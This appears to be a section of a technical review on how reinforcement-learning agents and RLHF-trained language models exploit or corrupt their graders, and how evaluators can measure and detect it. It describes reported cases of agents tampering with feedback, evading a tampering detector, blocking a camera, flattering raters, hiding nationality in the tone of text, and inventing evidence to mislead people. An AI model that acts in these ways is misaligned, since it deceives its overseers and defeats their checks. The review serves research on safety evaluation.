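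Everitt and colleagues first show that no agent can reliably learn the task without some assumption about the errors. Any world has a mirror image in which a state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1-r$ instead, and the errors are altered so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so if it earns 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. They use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

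They illustrate the result with a household robot that gets maximum reward for standing in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could distrust the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but judging from the rewards alone, the cake reward might equally be the false one. An evaluator who has only the log of approvals faces the same problem, however long the log is.

The theorem shows that any conclusion drawn from a grader's approval depends on an assumption about the grader's errors, which the evaluator has to justify with evidence other than the approval itself. It doesn't show that ordinary human approval is worthless, because it covers absurd graders as well as realistic ones, including some who approve exactly the wrong things.

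#### Assumptions that help

Everitt and colleagues then also assume that some states are known to be safe, meaning their observed rewards are correct, and that at most $k$ of the remaining risky states are corrupt. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still fail under these assumptions. They construct cases with $n$ risky states in which its average regret approaches $1 - 1/n$ per step, or 0.99 for 100 risky states, although only two states are corrupt. An agent that treats reward purely as evidence about the true reward does equally badly in such cases, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

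In a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles, one tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Another tile, the goal, had a true reward of 0.9. Over 100 runs of a million steps, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. It missed almost all of the true reward because the one wrongly scored tile looked slightly better than the goal.

The agent learns about each state only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2k$ different states, where $k$ is the maximum number of states that can give false reports. In the second case, a majority vote must be right. For example, if at most two states can give false reports, at least three of five reports are true.

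For an evaluator, the equivalent of the safe state is a trustworthy examination, such as bringing the robot's work back to a laboratory. The equivalent of the vote is judging the same behaviour from many viewpoints, but these judgements are independent evidence only if the error depends on where the observer stands. A second camera can expose a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object, but it will not help if the grader believes a wrong answer, and neither will asking colleagues who share that belief. Everitt and colleagues say that their assumption suits sensory errors and that a supervisor's misjudgements probably call for different assumptions.

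Another approach is *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among states with high observed reward instead of taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, the average regret is at most about 0.06. In the grid, quantilising agents earned true rewards of 0.67 to 0.77 when there were four goal tiles, but only 0.05 to 0.38 when there was one. Choosing at random among approved behaviours limits the harm when good behaviours outnumber the blind spots. In the example with 1,000 behaviours, random choice would still produce a bad one a third of the time.

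#### Looking for suspicious jumps

An evaluator can find some errors from rewards alone by making a stronger assumption. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that similar states have similar true rewards and that false rewards stand out. In their grids, the true rewards of neighbouring cells differed by at most 1, but a corrupt cell could show 11 next to cells showing 6 and 7. Their algorithm ranks cells by how badly they violate the first assumption, marks the worst ones as corrupt, and stops when the remaining cells are consistent. It then replaces each marked cell's reward with a cautious estimate based on the remaining cells.

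An agent that treated the corrupt rewards as accurate averaged 73 points of observed reward and 48 of true reward. With the algorithm, the average true reward was 64, the same as for an agent that received the true rewards. However, learning took about twice as many attempts.

An evaluator could look for similar jumps in a live grader's verdicts. If the owner rejects a kitchen with four plates on the counter but approves one with the same plates pushed slightly to the left, someone should check why the move changed the verdict. The approach needs a good measure of similarity, and it can raise false alarms when a small change matters, such as a mug placed just over the edge of a shelf. It will also miss a broad blind spot in which the grader approves a whole family of similar failures, because the verdict doesn't change from one to the next.

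*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about. This assumption suits errors that the agent itself causes. The agent then learns correctly from feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it took, because the extra amount favours no action over another. A grader's blind spot breaks this assumption because it raises approval for some actions and not for others.

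### Measuring the error rates

The remaining option is to measure $s$ and $f$ by having experts check a random sample of attempts that the live grader has judged. The experts should not see the grader's verdicts. The share of successes that the grader approved estimates $s$, and the share of failures that the grader approved estimates $f$. The sample must include rejected attempts, because otherwise both rates will come out at 100%.

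Suppose the experts audit 200 attempts by the robot that fools its owner. They would typically find 120 successes, of which the owner approved 114, and 80 failures, of which the owner approved 66. The estimate of $f$ is then 66/80, or 82.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 91%. An evaluator who had assumed 20% would know that something was wrong.

The competent robot is harder to audit because it rarely fails. A sample of 200 would contain about 13 failures, and if the owner had approved three of them, $f$ could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%. Staging extra failures to narrow that range can bias the estimate, because the evaluator's staged failures may differ from the robot's own. If the evaluator leaves dishes on the counter, the owner will reject nearly all of the staged failures, and the estimate of $f$ will be far too low for a robot that hides the dishes.

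#### When the correction is worth using

The corrected success rate inherits uncertainty from all three measured quantities. In the notation used here, Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts used to measure approval, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of failures and successes in the audit. In one of their examples, with $s = 0.9$, $f = 0.3$ and an approval rate of 30%, about 200 audited cases give a confidence interval 10 points wide, provided that $n$ is very large.

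The corrected success rate is imprecise when the grader can barely tell success from failure, because the denominator, $s - f$, is small. For the robot that fools its owner, $s - f$ is only 0.125. With 2,000 approval verdicts and an audit of 200, the corrected rate has a margin of about 34 points either way. The experts' audit found 120 successes in 200 attempts, which gives 60% with a margin of about 7 points and needs no correction.

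Real graders can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues examined seven language models as judges of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, using human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels to correct the judge. The correction did better on an easier benchmark.

Approval data can still slightly improve the estimate from the experts' count. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, favours PPI++, which starts from the audited success rate and adjusts it when the approval rate for audited attempts differs from the rate for all attempts. For the robot that fools its owner, the best adjustment is about a third of that difference. If the owner had approved 87% of the audited attempts but 90% of all attempts, the estimate would rise by one point.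 When the grader is nearly useless, the adjustment shrinks towards zero.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula, unlike these methods, still works when the audited attempts have a different success rate from the attempts under test, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same. An evaluator could then audit one policy and reuse the results for the next, which would save much expert time. But reuse depends on the independence assumption, which an agent breaks by exploiting the grader.

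#### Why the audit must follow the current policy

Fiedler tested this kind of reuse with language models. A judge model, Mistral Large, marked the reasoning of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice biology questions. It approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

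Neither model had been trained to please this judge, so the judge's error rates can differ between models without any exploitation. Training an agent on a grader's approval pushes the agent towards failures that the grader approves.

Fiedler also derives the size of the error. If the evaluator audits policy B and applies the results to policy A, the estimate of A's success rate is off by

$$\frac{p_A(s_A - s_B) + (1-p_A)(f_A - f_B)}{s_B - f_B}$$

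Let B be the competent kitchen robot and A the one that fools its owner. The owner approves 95% of successes from both, so the first term is zero. The second is $0.40 \times (0.825 - 0.20) = 0.25$, and dividing by 0.75 gives an error of 33 points, which is the whole gap between A's true 60% and its "corrected" 93%.

Finding no clear difference between the grader's error rates on two policies is not enough to justify reusing one policy's correction for the other. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found that the difference in the judge's overall quality for the two models could have been due to chance. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the reused correction put it 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

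The audit should therefore sample attempts by the policy under test, in the situations where the evaluator wants to know its success rate. An audit of an earlier copy, another agent or human work measures how the grader judges their failures, not those of the policy under test. The experts need a new sample after any substantial further training.

Evaluators who save copies of the policy during training can also audit several of them and compare the false-approval rates. If the grader approved 20% of an early copy's failures but 80% of a late copy's, the grader may have become careless. To check, the evaluator should mix recordings of the early copy's failures into the grader's current work. If the grader still rejects most of them, the grader's standards have held, and the rate rose because the agent's failures changed.

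## Checking whether the agent's actions change the grader's judgement

An audit can show that a grader approves more of an agent's failures than before, but not whether the agent caused the change. To find out, the evaluator has to test how the agent's behaviour affects the grader's verdicts other than by changing the result.

### The independence assumption and how it fails

Let $Y$ be 1 if the agent did the task and 0 if it didn't, and let $V$ be 1 if the grader approved the attempt. Let $h$ be everything the agent did, in this attempt and in earlier ones, and let $\pi$ be its policy. The independence assumption is

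$$P(V=1 \mid Y, h, \pi) = P(V=1 \mid Y)$$

Given the result, the agent's behaviour and policy don't affect the chance of approval. The right-hand side has only two possible values, the correct-approval rate when $Y=1$ and the false-approval rate when $Y=0$, so the correction formula needs only these two numbers to describe a grader.

The assumption can fail in at least three ways:

- The grader judges each attempt relative to the agent's past behaviour.
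- The agent controls what the grader sees.
- The agent changes the grader's opinions, or interferes with the feedback on its way from the grader.

Not all influence on the grader is exploitation. Trainers commonly expect more of an agent that usually does well. An assistant may shorten a log that nobody would read in full, or change a user's mind with a good argument. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a collision alarm, which is supposed to change how people drive. An evaluator who detects influence on the grader therefore still needs to measure whether the agent did the task.

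### Judging relative to past behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, labelled with punishments such as scolding and rewards such as treats.

Each dog followed a script for three walks. On the first two, a "bad" dog went straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback each dog received for the first step of that walk.

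| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that people who had seen a better dog punished. Feedback after bad behaviour differed clearly from feedback in each of the other groups (p < 0.01), but the difference between the "alright" and "good" groups could be due to chance. The researchers also told people at the start how good their dog was, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of watching the dog from the effect of being told about it. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show an agent exploiting a grader.

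MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the return it can expect if it follows its policy from $s$ onward.

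Feedback of this kind can make an improving agent look as if it is getting worse. Suppose the right move is worth 10 and the wrong move is worth 0. An agent that makes the right move 20% of the time has an expected return of 2, so the right move earns feedback of $10-2=8$. Once the agent makes the right move 90% of the time, its expected return is 9 and the right move earns only 1. An evaluator who tracked the feedback for right moves would see it fall as the agent improved.

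The average feedback over all moves doesn't show how well the agent performs, because the average advantage of a policy's own actions is always zero. At 20% success, it is $0.2 \times 8 + 0.8 \times (-2) = 0$, and at 90% it is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-9) = 0$. Real trainers give more praise than this formula predicts, and their feedback may tail off because they are tired. The slider experiment is stronger evidence than tapering alone because tiredness can't explain why one group praised a step that the others punished.

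An agent could in principle exploit this habit by doing badly on purpose and then collecting praise for improving. Whether this would earn more praise than punishment depends on how heavily people punish going back to bad behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues didn't measure this, because no dog in their experiment did that.

An evaluator can remove much of the effect by showing graders recordings from different stages of training in random order, without saying which stage each one came from. The graders then have no reason to expect more from the later recordings.

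### Controlling what the grader sees

In the software examples from Lang and colleagues, the grader sees only a log and has to guess what happened. Let $o$ be the log, $B(x \mid o)$ the grader's belief that events $x$ produced it, and $G(x)$ the true return of those events. The return that the grader expects is

$$\sum_x B(x \mid o)\,G(x)$$

Two attempts that produce the same log therefore look equally good, even if one succeeded and the other failed.

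Suppose an installation prints a message only if it fails. Success is worth 5, and failing or skipping the job is worth 0. A grader who thinks an empty log has a 90% chance of meaning success and a 10% chance of meaning the assistant skipped the job values the empty log at $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. If installations succeed half the time, attempting one earns an average of 2.25 from this grader, while skipping it earns 4.5. The true average values are 2.5 for attempting and 0 for skipping.

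Lang and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulation. When the simulated grader was 90% confident that silence meant success, standard training produced an assistant that skipped the installation. When the grader was only 10% confident, the assistant installed the package but printed a long log that the grader disliked. The best policy in both cases was to install the package with default settings.

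Training that accounted for the grader's beliefs found that policy in both cases, but it failed in another case, where the assistant could suppress error messages. There, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the grader's choices couldn't be used to work out how much each of those two outcomes was worth.

Lang and colleagues also point out that a grader who knew the agent's exact policy, and how the computer would respond to it, could give correct feedback on average without seeing anything. Using the agent's past to judge an attempt can therefore make a grader more accurate, even though it violates the independence assumption.

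Agents that plan ahead can change what the grader sees and then exploit that change. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a grid with two blocks, where the agent was supposed to push only one into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead pushed a block in front of the camera and then scored with both blocks.

However, an assistant can withhold information without having bad intentions or bad training. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that share the person's goals perfectly. It defines an action as interfering with observation if it leaves the person with less information than another action that has the same effect on the world. The paper proves that the best assistant must sometimes take such an action. The assistant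 may do so to signal something that only it knows, to learn the person's preferences from the choice they make, or to spare a fallible person a confusing decision. It doesn't need to interfere to learn preferences if the person can tell it what they want.

An evaluator who finds that an assistant trims its logs should check whether the trimming changes which attempts graders approve. The evaluator can show the full logs to a randomly chosen group of graders and the trimmed logs to the rest. If graders approve 80% of failed attempts when they see trimmed logs but only 20% when they see full logs, while their approval of successful attempts barely changes, the trimming was hiding failures.

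### Changing the grader or the feedback

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes *wireheading*, in which an agent manipulates the measurement of its reward, from exploiting a reward that measures the wrong thing. A human grader's opinions are part of the measurement, and an agent that talks to the grader can change those opinions. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, participants' beliefs shifted by an average of 15.8 percentage points in conversations with language models.

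Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe such problems with a *corrupt feedback Markov decision process*. This extends the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning by separating the feedback that the grader would give from the feedback that the agent receives. Each step works as follows:

1. In situation $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and submits a query $k$, which is usually a request to rate an action.
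2. The grader's uninfluenced answer is the *true feedback*, $d = \delta(s,k)$.
3. The agent's action changes the situation to $s'$, which includes the grader's state of mind.
4. The agent receives the *observed feedback*, $\tilde d = c(s',k,d)$, where $c$ is the *corruption function*.

In ordinary training, the query is the action the agent took. For a personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues base the true feedback on the user's preferences before any manipulation. The corruption function covers anything that later distorts this feedback, and the agent receives the same number whether it has made the user dependent on addictive games or tampered with the software that records ratings.

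"True" feedback in this sense can still be wrong about the task if the grader makes mistakes that the agent didn't cause. The framework separates these mistakes from the agent's influence, but the theory of decoupled approval assumes that the grader makes no such mistakes.

### Why decoupled approval works

If the corruption function can be anything, no method can guarantee success, as the impossibility result by Everitt and colleagues implies. Uesato and colleagues therefore rely on the assumption mentioned earlier, that tampering adds the same offset to the feedback whichever action the query is about:

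$$c(s',k,d) = d + c_{s'}$$

In one scheme, the agent describes a proposed action and waits for a person to rate it before acting. The action can't affect its own rating because it hasn't happened yet. However, this is impractical because a person would have to be available before every action.

Decoupled approval achieves something similar without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the grader to rate the other, then updates its policy using only that rating. The rating should reflect the action's long-term consequences, so the agent learns to prefer actions with higher ratings and doesn't add up future rewards.

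For an agent that adjusts its action probabilities directly, the proof is short. Let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable parameters, and let $g(k) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ be the direction in which changing them makes action $k$ more likely. The average update is proportional to

$$E[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,g(k)] = E[\delta(s,k)\,g(k)] + E[c_{s'}]\,E[g(k)]$$

The last term can be split into two averages because the offset depends on the action that the agent carried out, which it drew independently of $k$. The second of those averages is zero:

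$$E[g(k)] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Action probabilities always sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. If the agent's influence raises every rating equally, the average update to its policy is therefore the same as it would have been with uninfluenced feedback.

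#### An example with flattery

Suppose an assistant can either do honest work, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the user, which deserves 0. Flattery also puts the user in a good mood, which adds 2 to their next rating.

| What the assistant does | Rating of honest work | Rating of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Flattery | 3 | 2 |

With ordinary feedback, the user rates only what the assistant has just done. Honest work gets a rating of 1 and flattery gets 2, so the assistant learns to flatter. With decoupled feedback, the user may rate either action, regardless of which one the assistant has just taken. If the assistant flatters a fraction $p$ of the time, the average rating is $1+2p$ for honest work and $2p$ for flattery. Flattery raises both averages by the same amount, so honest work stays ahead by 1 whatever the value of $p$.

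The comparison works only if the policy stays the same while the evaluator collects the ratings. Suppose the assistant flatters 10% of the time early in training and 90% of the time later, and the user answers 100 queries in each period. Queries come from the same policy as actions, so 90 of the early queries concern honest work and 10 concern flattery, and the later counts are reversed. Honest work has an average rating of 1.2 early and 2.8 later, while flattery has 0.2 early and 1.8 later. Honest work is rated a full point higher in each period, but pooling the periods gives it an average of 1.36 and flattery an average of 1.64.

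Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem with Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They fixed it by giving more weight to ratings of actions the agent rarely asks about. In a small test problem, the agent favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with this correction and 15% of runs without it. With ordinary approval, no runs reached that level.

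### Results in REALab

REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks represents the current feedback, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes the number it receives. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 points, and collecting it ends the attempt, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

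Uesato and colleagues counted an attempt as tampering if the feedback the agent read from the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the feedback the system had written there. They measured task performance separately, using the true score.

| Training method | Attempts with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
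| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, with no blocks to interfere with it | 6% | 14.8 |

"Policy gradient" is the proof's method, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

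Much of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. An agent that learns only from the immediate rating has no incentive to seek out a block, though it will take one it passes. Decoupling reduced tampering by a further 14 percentage points with Q-learning and 12 with policy gradients. These figures are averages over two training runs, with 5,000 test attempts each.

In a second task, agents trained by approval tampered in 1–3% of attempts, with or without decoupling, while agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 68%. The simulated approver in this task already discouraged tampering, so decoupling could add little. A clearer test used 1,000 small, randomly generated problems in which corruption could be larger than the rewards. Decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the approver's true return in all of these problems, while ordinary approval did so in 35%.

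The approver in all of these experiments was a neural network, not a person. It had learned the task from the true reward, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. The results support the theory for a physical feedback channel and an accurate approver, but they are weak evidence about flattery or persuasion.

Uesato and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty from a tampering detector. The detector fired in 98% of attempts by an agent trained without it. The agent trained with the penalty learned a way to evade the detector, by moving both blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of its attempts, and in 46% of its attempts it tampered without setting off the detector. Any check for influence on a grader should therefore be kept out of training, like the task measure.

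### Four checks for influence

Decoupled approval, context swapping and MONA are training methods. The following checks use their ideas to detect influence on a human grader. This use is an inference from the papers, which did not test it.

#### Approval before and after execution

The evaluator can ask the grader to rate a description of the agent's next action, and then to rate the same action after the agent has taken it. In the flattery example, honest work would receive 1 both times, while flattery would receive 0 the first time and 2 the second.

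The evaluator should write the description of the agent's plan, since an agent that writes its own description can make a poor plan sound good. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained on approval of its plans still has an incentive to manipulate the person approving them.

A higher rating afterwards may also be justified, because the grader has learned how things turned out. To separate this from influence, the evaluator can show the outcome to a second grader who has had no contact with the agent. If both graders raise their ratings equally, the outcome probably explains the change, but if only the original grader does, the agent may have influenced them. The evaluator can also look at failures separately, since a grader has little legitimate reason to rate a plan higher after seeing it fail.

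#### Ratings of actions not taken

At randomly chosen moments, the evaluator can ask the grader to rate an action that the agent did not take. With enough answers, the evaluator can fill in all four cells of the flattery table. Ordinary feedback supplies only the ratings of honest work after honest work and of flattery after flattery. From the other two cells, the evaluator can see that flattery also raises the rating of honest work from 1 to 3, which the quality of that work can't explain.

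The evaluator should freeze the agent's policy, for the reason given above. What the agent does before each query should be random, or the evaluator may mistake a coincidence for influence, for example if an assistant flatters mainly users who are already in a good mood. If the policy always does the same thing in a given situation, the evaluator can script the two versions instead.

The number of ratings needed depends on how much people's ratings vary. In the virtual dog experiment, the standard deviation within each group was about 22 points on the 100-point scale. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift at the 5% significance level requires

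$$n = \frac{2 \times 22^2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{10^2} \approx 76$$

independent ratings after each kind of behaviour. A 5-point shift requires about 300.

#### Graders swapped midway

If graders are rotated, an agent that has won over one grader has to start again with the next. Krueger and colleagues use a similar idea in training, called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of an environment so that no learner stays long enough to benefit from changing it. This removed the incentive to change the environment in their small test problems but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender.

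An evaluator can test whether the agent has influenced its graders by replacing some of them, chosen at random, halfway through and having both the old and new graders rate the next few attempts. If the old graders give higher ratings, the agent may have influenced them, but they may also have been more generous all along. Differences between graders can be large. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), the fortnight of an agent's interview explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. One overall adjustment for leniency wasn't enough, because a reviewer could be stricter than a colleague on some questions and more lenient on others.

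The evaluator should measure the graders' standards before any of them works with the agent. Suppose that two graders rate the same 20 recordings of the agent, and the first gives an average of 6.0 and the second 5.0. Only the first then works with the agent for a week, and both rate the recordings again, giving averages of 7.5 and 5.2. The first grader's average rose by 1.5 and the second's by 0.2, so the week with the agent accounts for a rise of about 1.3. To check whether any week of grading would have had this effect, the evaluator can have a third grader spend the week with a reference agent known to do the task honestly. In practice, the evaluator would need several people in each group.

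Newcomers also don't know how the agent usually behaves, while the old graders do. Since people judge relative to past behaviour, a newcomer may rate the same attempt differently even if the agent hasn't influenced anyone. Showing newcomers a few earlier attempts, without the agent's conversation with the old grader, reduces this problem.

#### Re-grading by people who never met the agent

The earlier comparison of chatbot ratings showed that a gap between live graders and outsiders doesn't by itself prove that the agent influenced anyone. In *Substance over Style* (2025), three experts re-rated 155 transcripts of users' conversations with coaching agents, and agreement was also only low to moderate.

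Comparing the gap between live graders' and outsiders' ratings across agents is more informative. If live graders rate a reference agent half a point higher than outsiders do, but the agent under test two points higher, the extra 1.5 points need an explanation. The agent under test may have given its users something of value that outsiders can't see in a transcript. The task measure can help rule that out.

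When a live grader and an outsider disagree about a fact, evaluators should be careful about leaving the check to a language model. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave models the log of a simple game and one independently verified result, and asked whether the scorekeeper was honest. One result was enough to settle this, because a scorekeeper who started lying lied in every later round. Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying scorekeeper but also called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. The models were older and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so current models may do better.

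### Influence that the checks miss

The proof for decoupled approval requires the offset to be the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise their own ratings but not those of other actions. For example, an assistant might tell its user that compliments are a sign of good service.

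Suppose that flattery now adds 2 to the user's next rating only if that rating is for flattery. If the assistant flatters on a share $p$ of occasions, flattery receives an average rating of $2p$, while honest work always receives 1. Decoupled approval therefore favours honest work when $p$ is below 0.5 and flattery when it is above. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that the method may still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. But an agent that has already learned to flatter may do so too often for decoupling to help.

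A test can still detect this kind of influence, because flattery gets a rating of 0 after honest work but 2 after earlier flattery. The test fails if the influence lasts. In REALab, moving one of the two blocks corrupts only the next reading, but moving the other corrupts every reading from then on. If a single compliment makes a user generous for the rest of the day, ratings after honest work will soon be as inflated as ratings after flattery. The evaluator then needs ratings from before the user met the agent, or from a grader who has never met it.

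This check also misses any blind spot the grader had from the start, because the grader gives the same wrong rating before and after contact with the agent. Only a measure of task performance or an expert with a better view can reveal it.

To rate a proposed or hypothetical action, the grader must also foresee its consequences. Uesato and colleagues note that this is harder than rating what happened, and that people would find it easier to rate a choice of destination than individual motor commands. Experts can also misjudge good actions. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A before-and-after check would show a sharp rise in approval for that move, even though the program had influenced nobody.

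Letting graders see the outcome first would solve this problem but could bring back another. Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten version. Nationality helped predict the correct decision, but the model was not supposed to use it. When approval for the rewriting step came from another model's judgement of the text, the trained model didn't pass on the nationality. When approval was instead based on the results of loan decisions made by a frozen copy of the model, the trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. An evaluator can collect ratings both with and without the outcome and compare them, but has to investigate the cases where they differ.

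## Testing language models that paid raters judge

Companies that train language models often pay people to judge the models' answers, usually under time pressure. If the questions have known answers, an evaluator can test whether training on these judgments makes a model better at the task or only better at winning approval. The evaluator collects answers from before and after training, gives people a few minutes to judge each one without telling them which version wrote it, and compares their verdicts with the known answers.

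These raters don't have to be the people whose judgements trained the model. If the training reward came from a reward model, the test shows whether a policy that learned to score well with it can also persuade a person to accept wrong answers.

### What to compare

For each version of the model, the evaluator needs its accuracy, its approval rate, the share of raters' verdicts that are wrong, and the false-approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. As with a live grader, the warning sign is that approval rises but accuracy does not. If the false-approval rate also rises, the model has become better at getting wrong answers approved.

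The false-approval rate can be misleading because the two versions may fail on different questions. Suppose the untrained model gets 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones wrong, and raters approve 20% of its wrong answers to the easy questions and 60% of its wrong answers to the hard ones, for a false-approval rate of 40%. If training corrects all the easy answers and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 60%, although no wrong answer has become more convincing. Comparing the rates only on questions that both versions got wrong avoids this problem.

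Raters also need to see enough correct and incorrect answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), people had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a maths problem. For each problem, the researchers collected up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each of several versions of the model, including two from different stages of the same training run. They obtained 15,983 judgements.

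### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues ran the test on reading comprehension and programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer to each question. The model had to choose one and argue for it, so when both versions of the model were wrong, they had chosen the same answer and differed only in their arguments. The programming problems came from APPS and had an average of 34 official tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

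For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Each group judged both versions of the model on 250 questions and earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had already rejected applicants who were careless or agreed with the model blindly, so ordinary raters might be easier to fool.

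No live grader supplied the training reward. The reading model was trained twice, with different reward models:

- The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study of AI debate.
- The general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between raters.

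| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False-approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three settings. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters' verdicts were wrong more than half the time.

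The false-approval rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, roughly 100 per task. They therefore directly contradict the independence assumption, because the chance of approval depended on which version wrote the wrong answer. If each answer received one verdict, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would be about 11 to 38 percentage points in the first row and 5 to 32 in the last.

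Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters can't explain the results. Raters didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on both versions' reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained reading model invented evidence, including statistics, that raters found more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet only the untrained model's program failed the raters' tests. In another example, both programs were wrong, but the trained model's passed more of the official tests (44.7% against 34.2%). If training often brought wrong programs closer to correct, some of the extra approval reflects an improvement that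 all-or-nothing scoring doesn't count.

Wen and colleagues also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Similar probes had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when given a trigger. On the model trained with the programming reward, the probe did little better than chance. One possible reason is that this model didn't represent its wrong programs as wrong.

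As a control, the researchers trained models with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the false-approval rate rose much less than with the original rewards. They concluded that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because of flaws in the original rewards.

### What the reanalysis found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that bugs in the training code may explain much of the effect. They were not sceptical of the general idea, since they had planned to build on the experiment and Carroll had co-written the study of simulated users discussed earlier.

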